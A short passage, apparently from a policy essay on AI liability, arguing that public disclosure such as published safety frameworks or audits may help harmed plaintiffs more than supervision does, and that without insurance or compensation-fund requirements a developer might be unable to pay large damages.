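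Disclosure may help victims more than supervision does at this point. A lawyer can quote a published framework or an Illinois audit to show that the developer ignored its own precautions. A confidential Model Report might contain better evidence, but the family could struggle to get it.

A plaintiff who wins might still not collect the full damages, because the laws do not require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund. Damage of $50 billion would be two and a half times this developer's annual revenue, and a smaller company could go bankrupt after paying only a fraction of what it owed.
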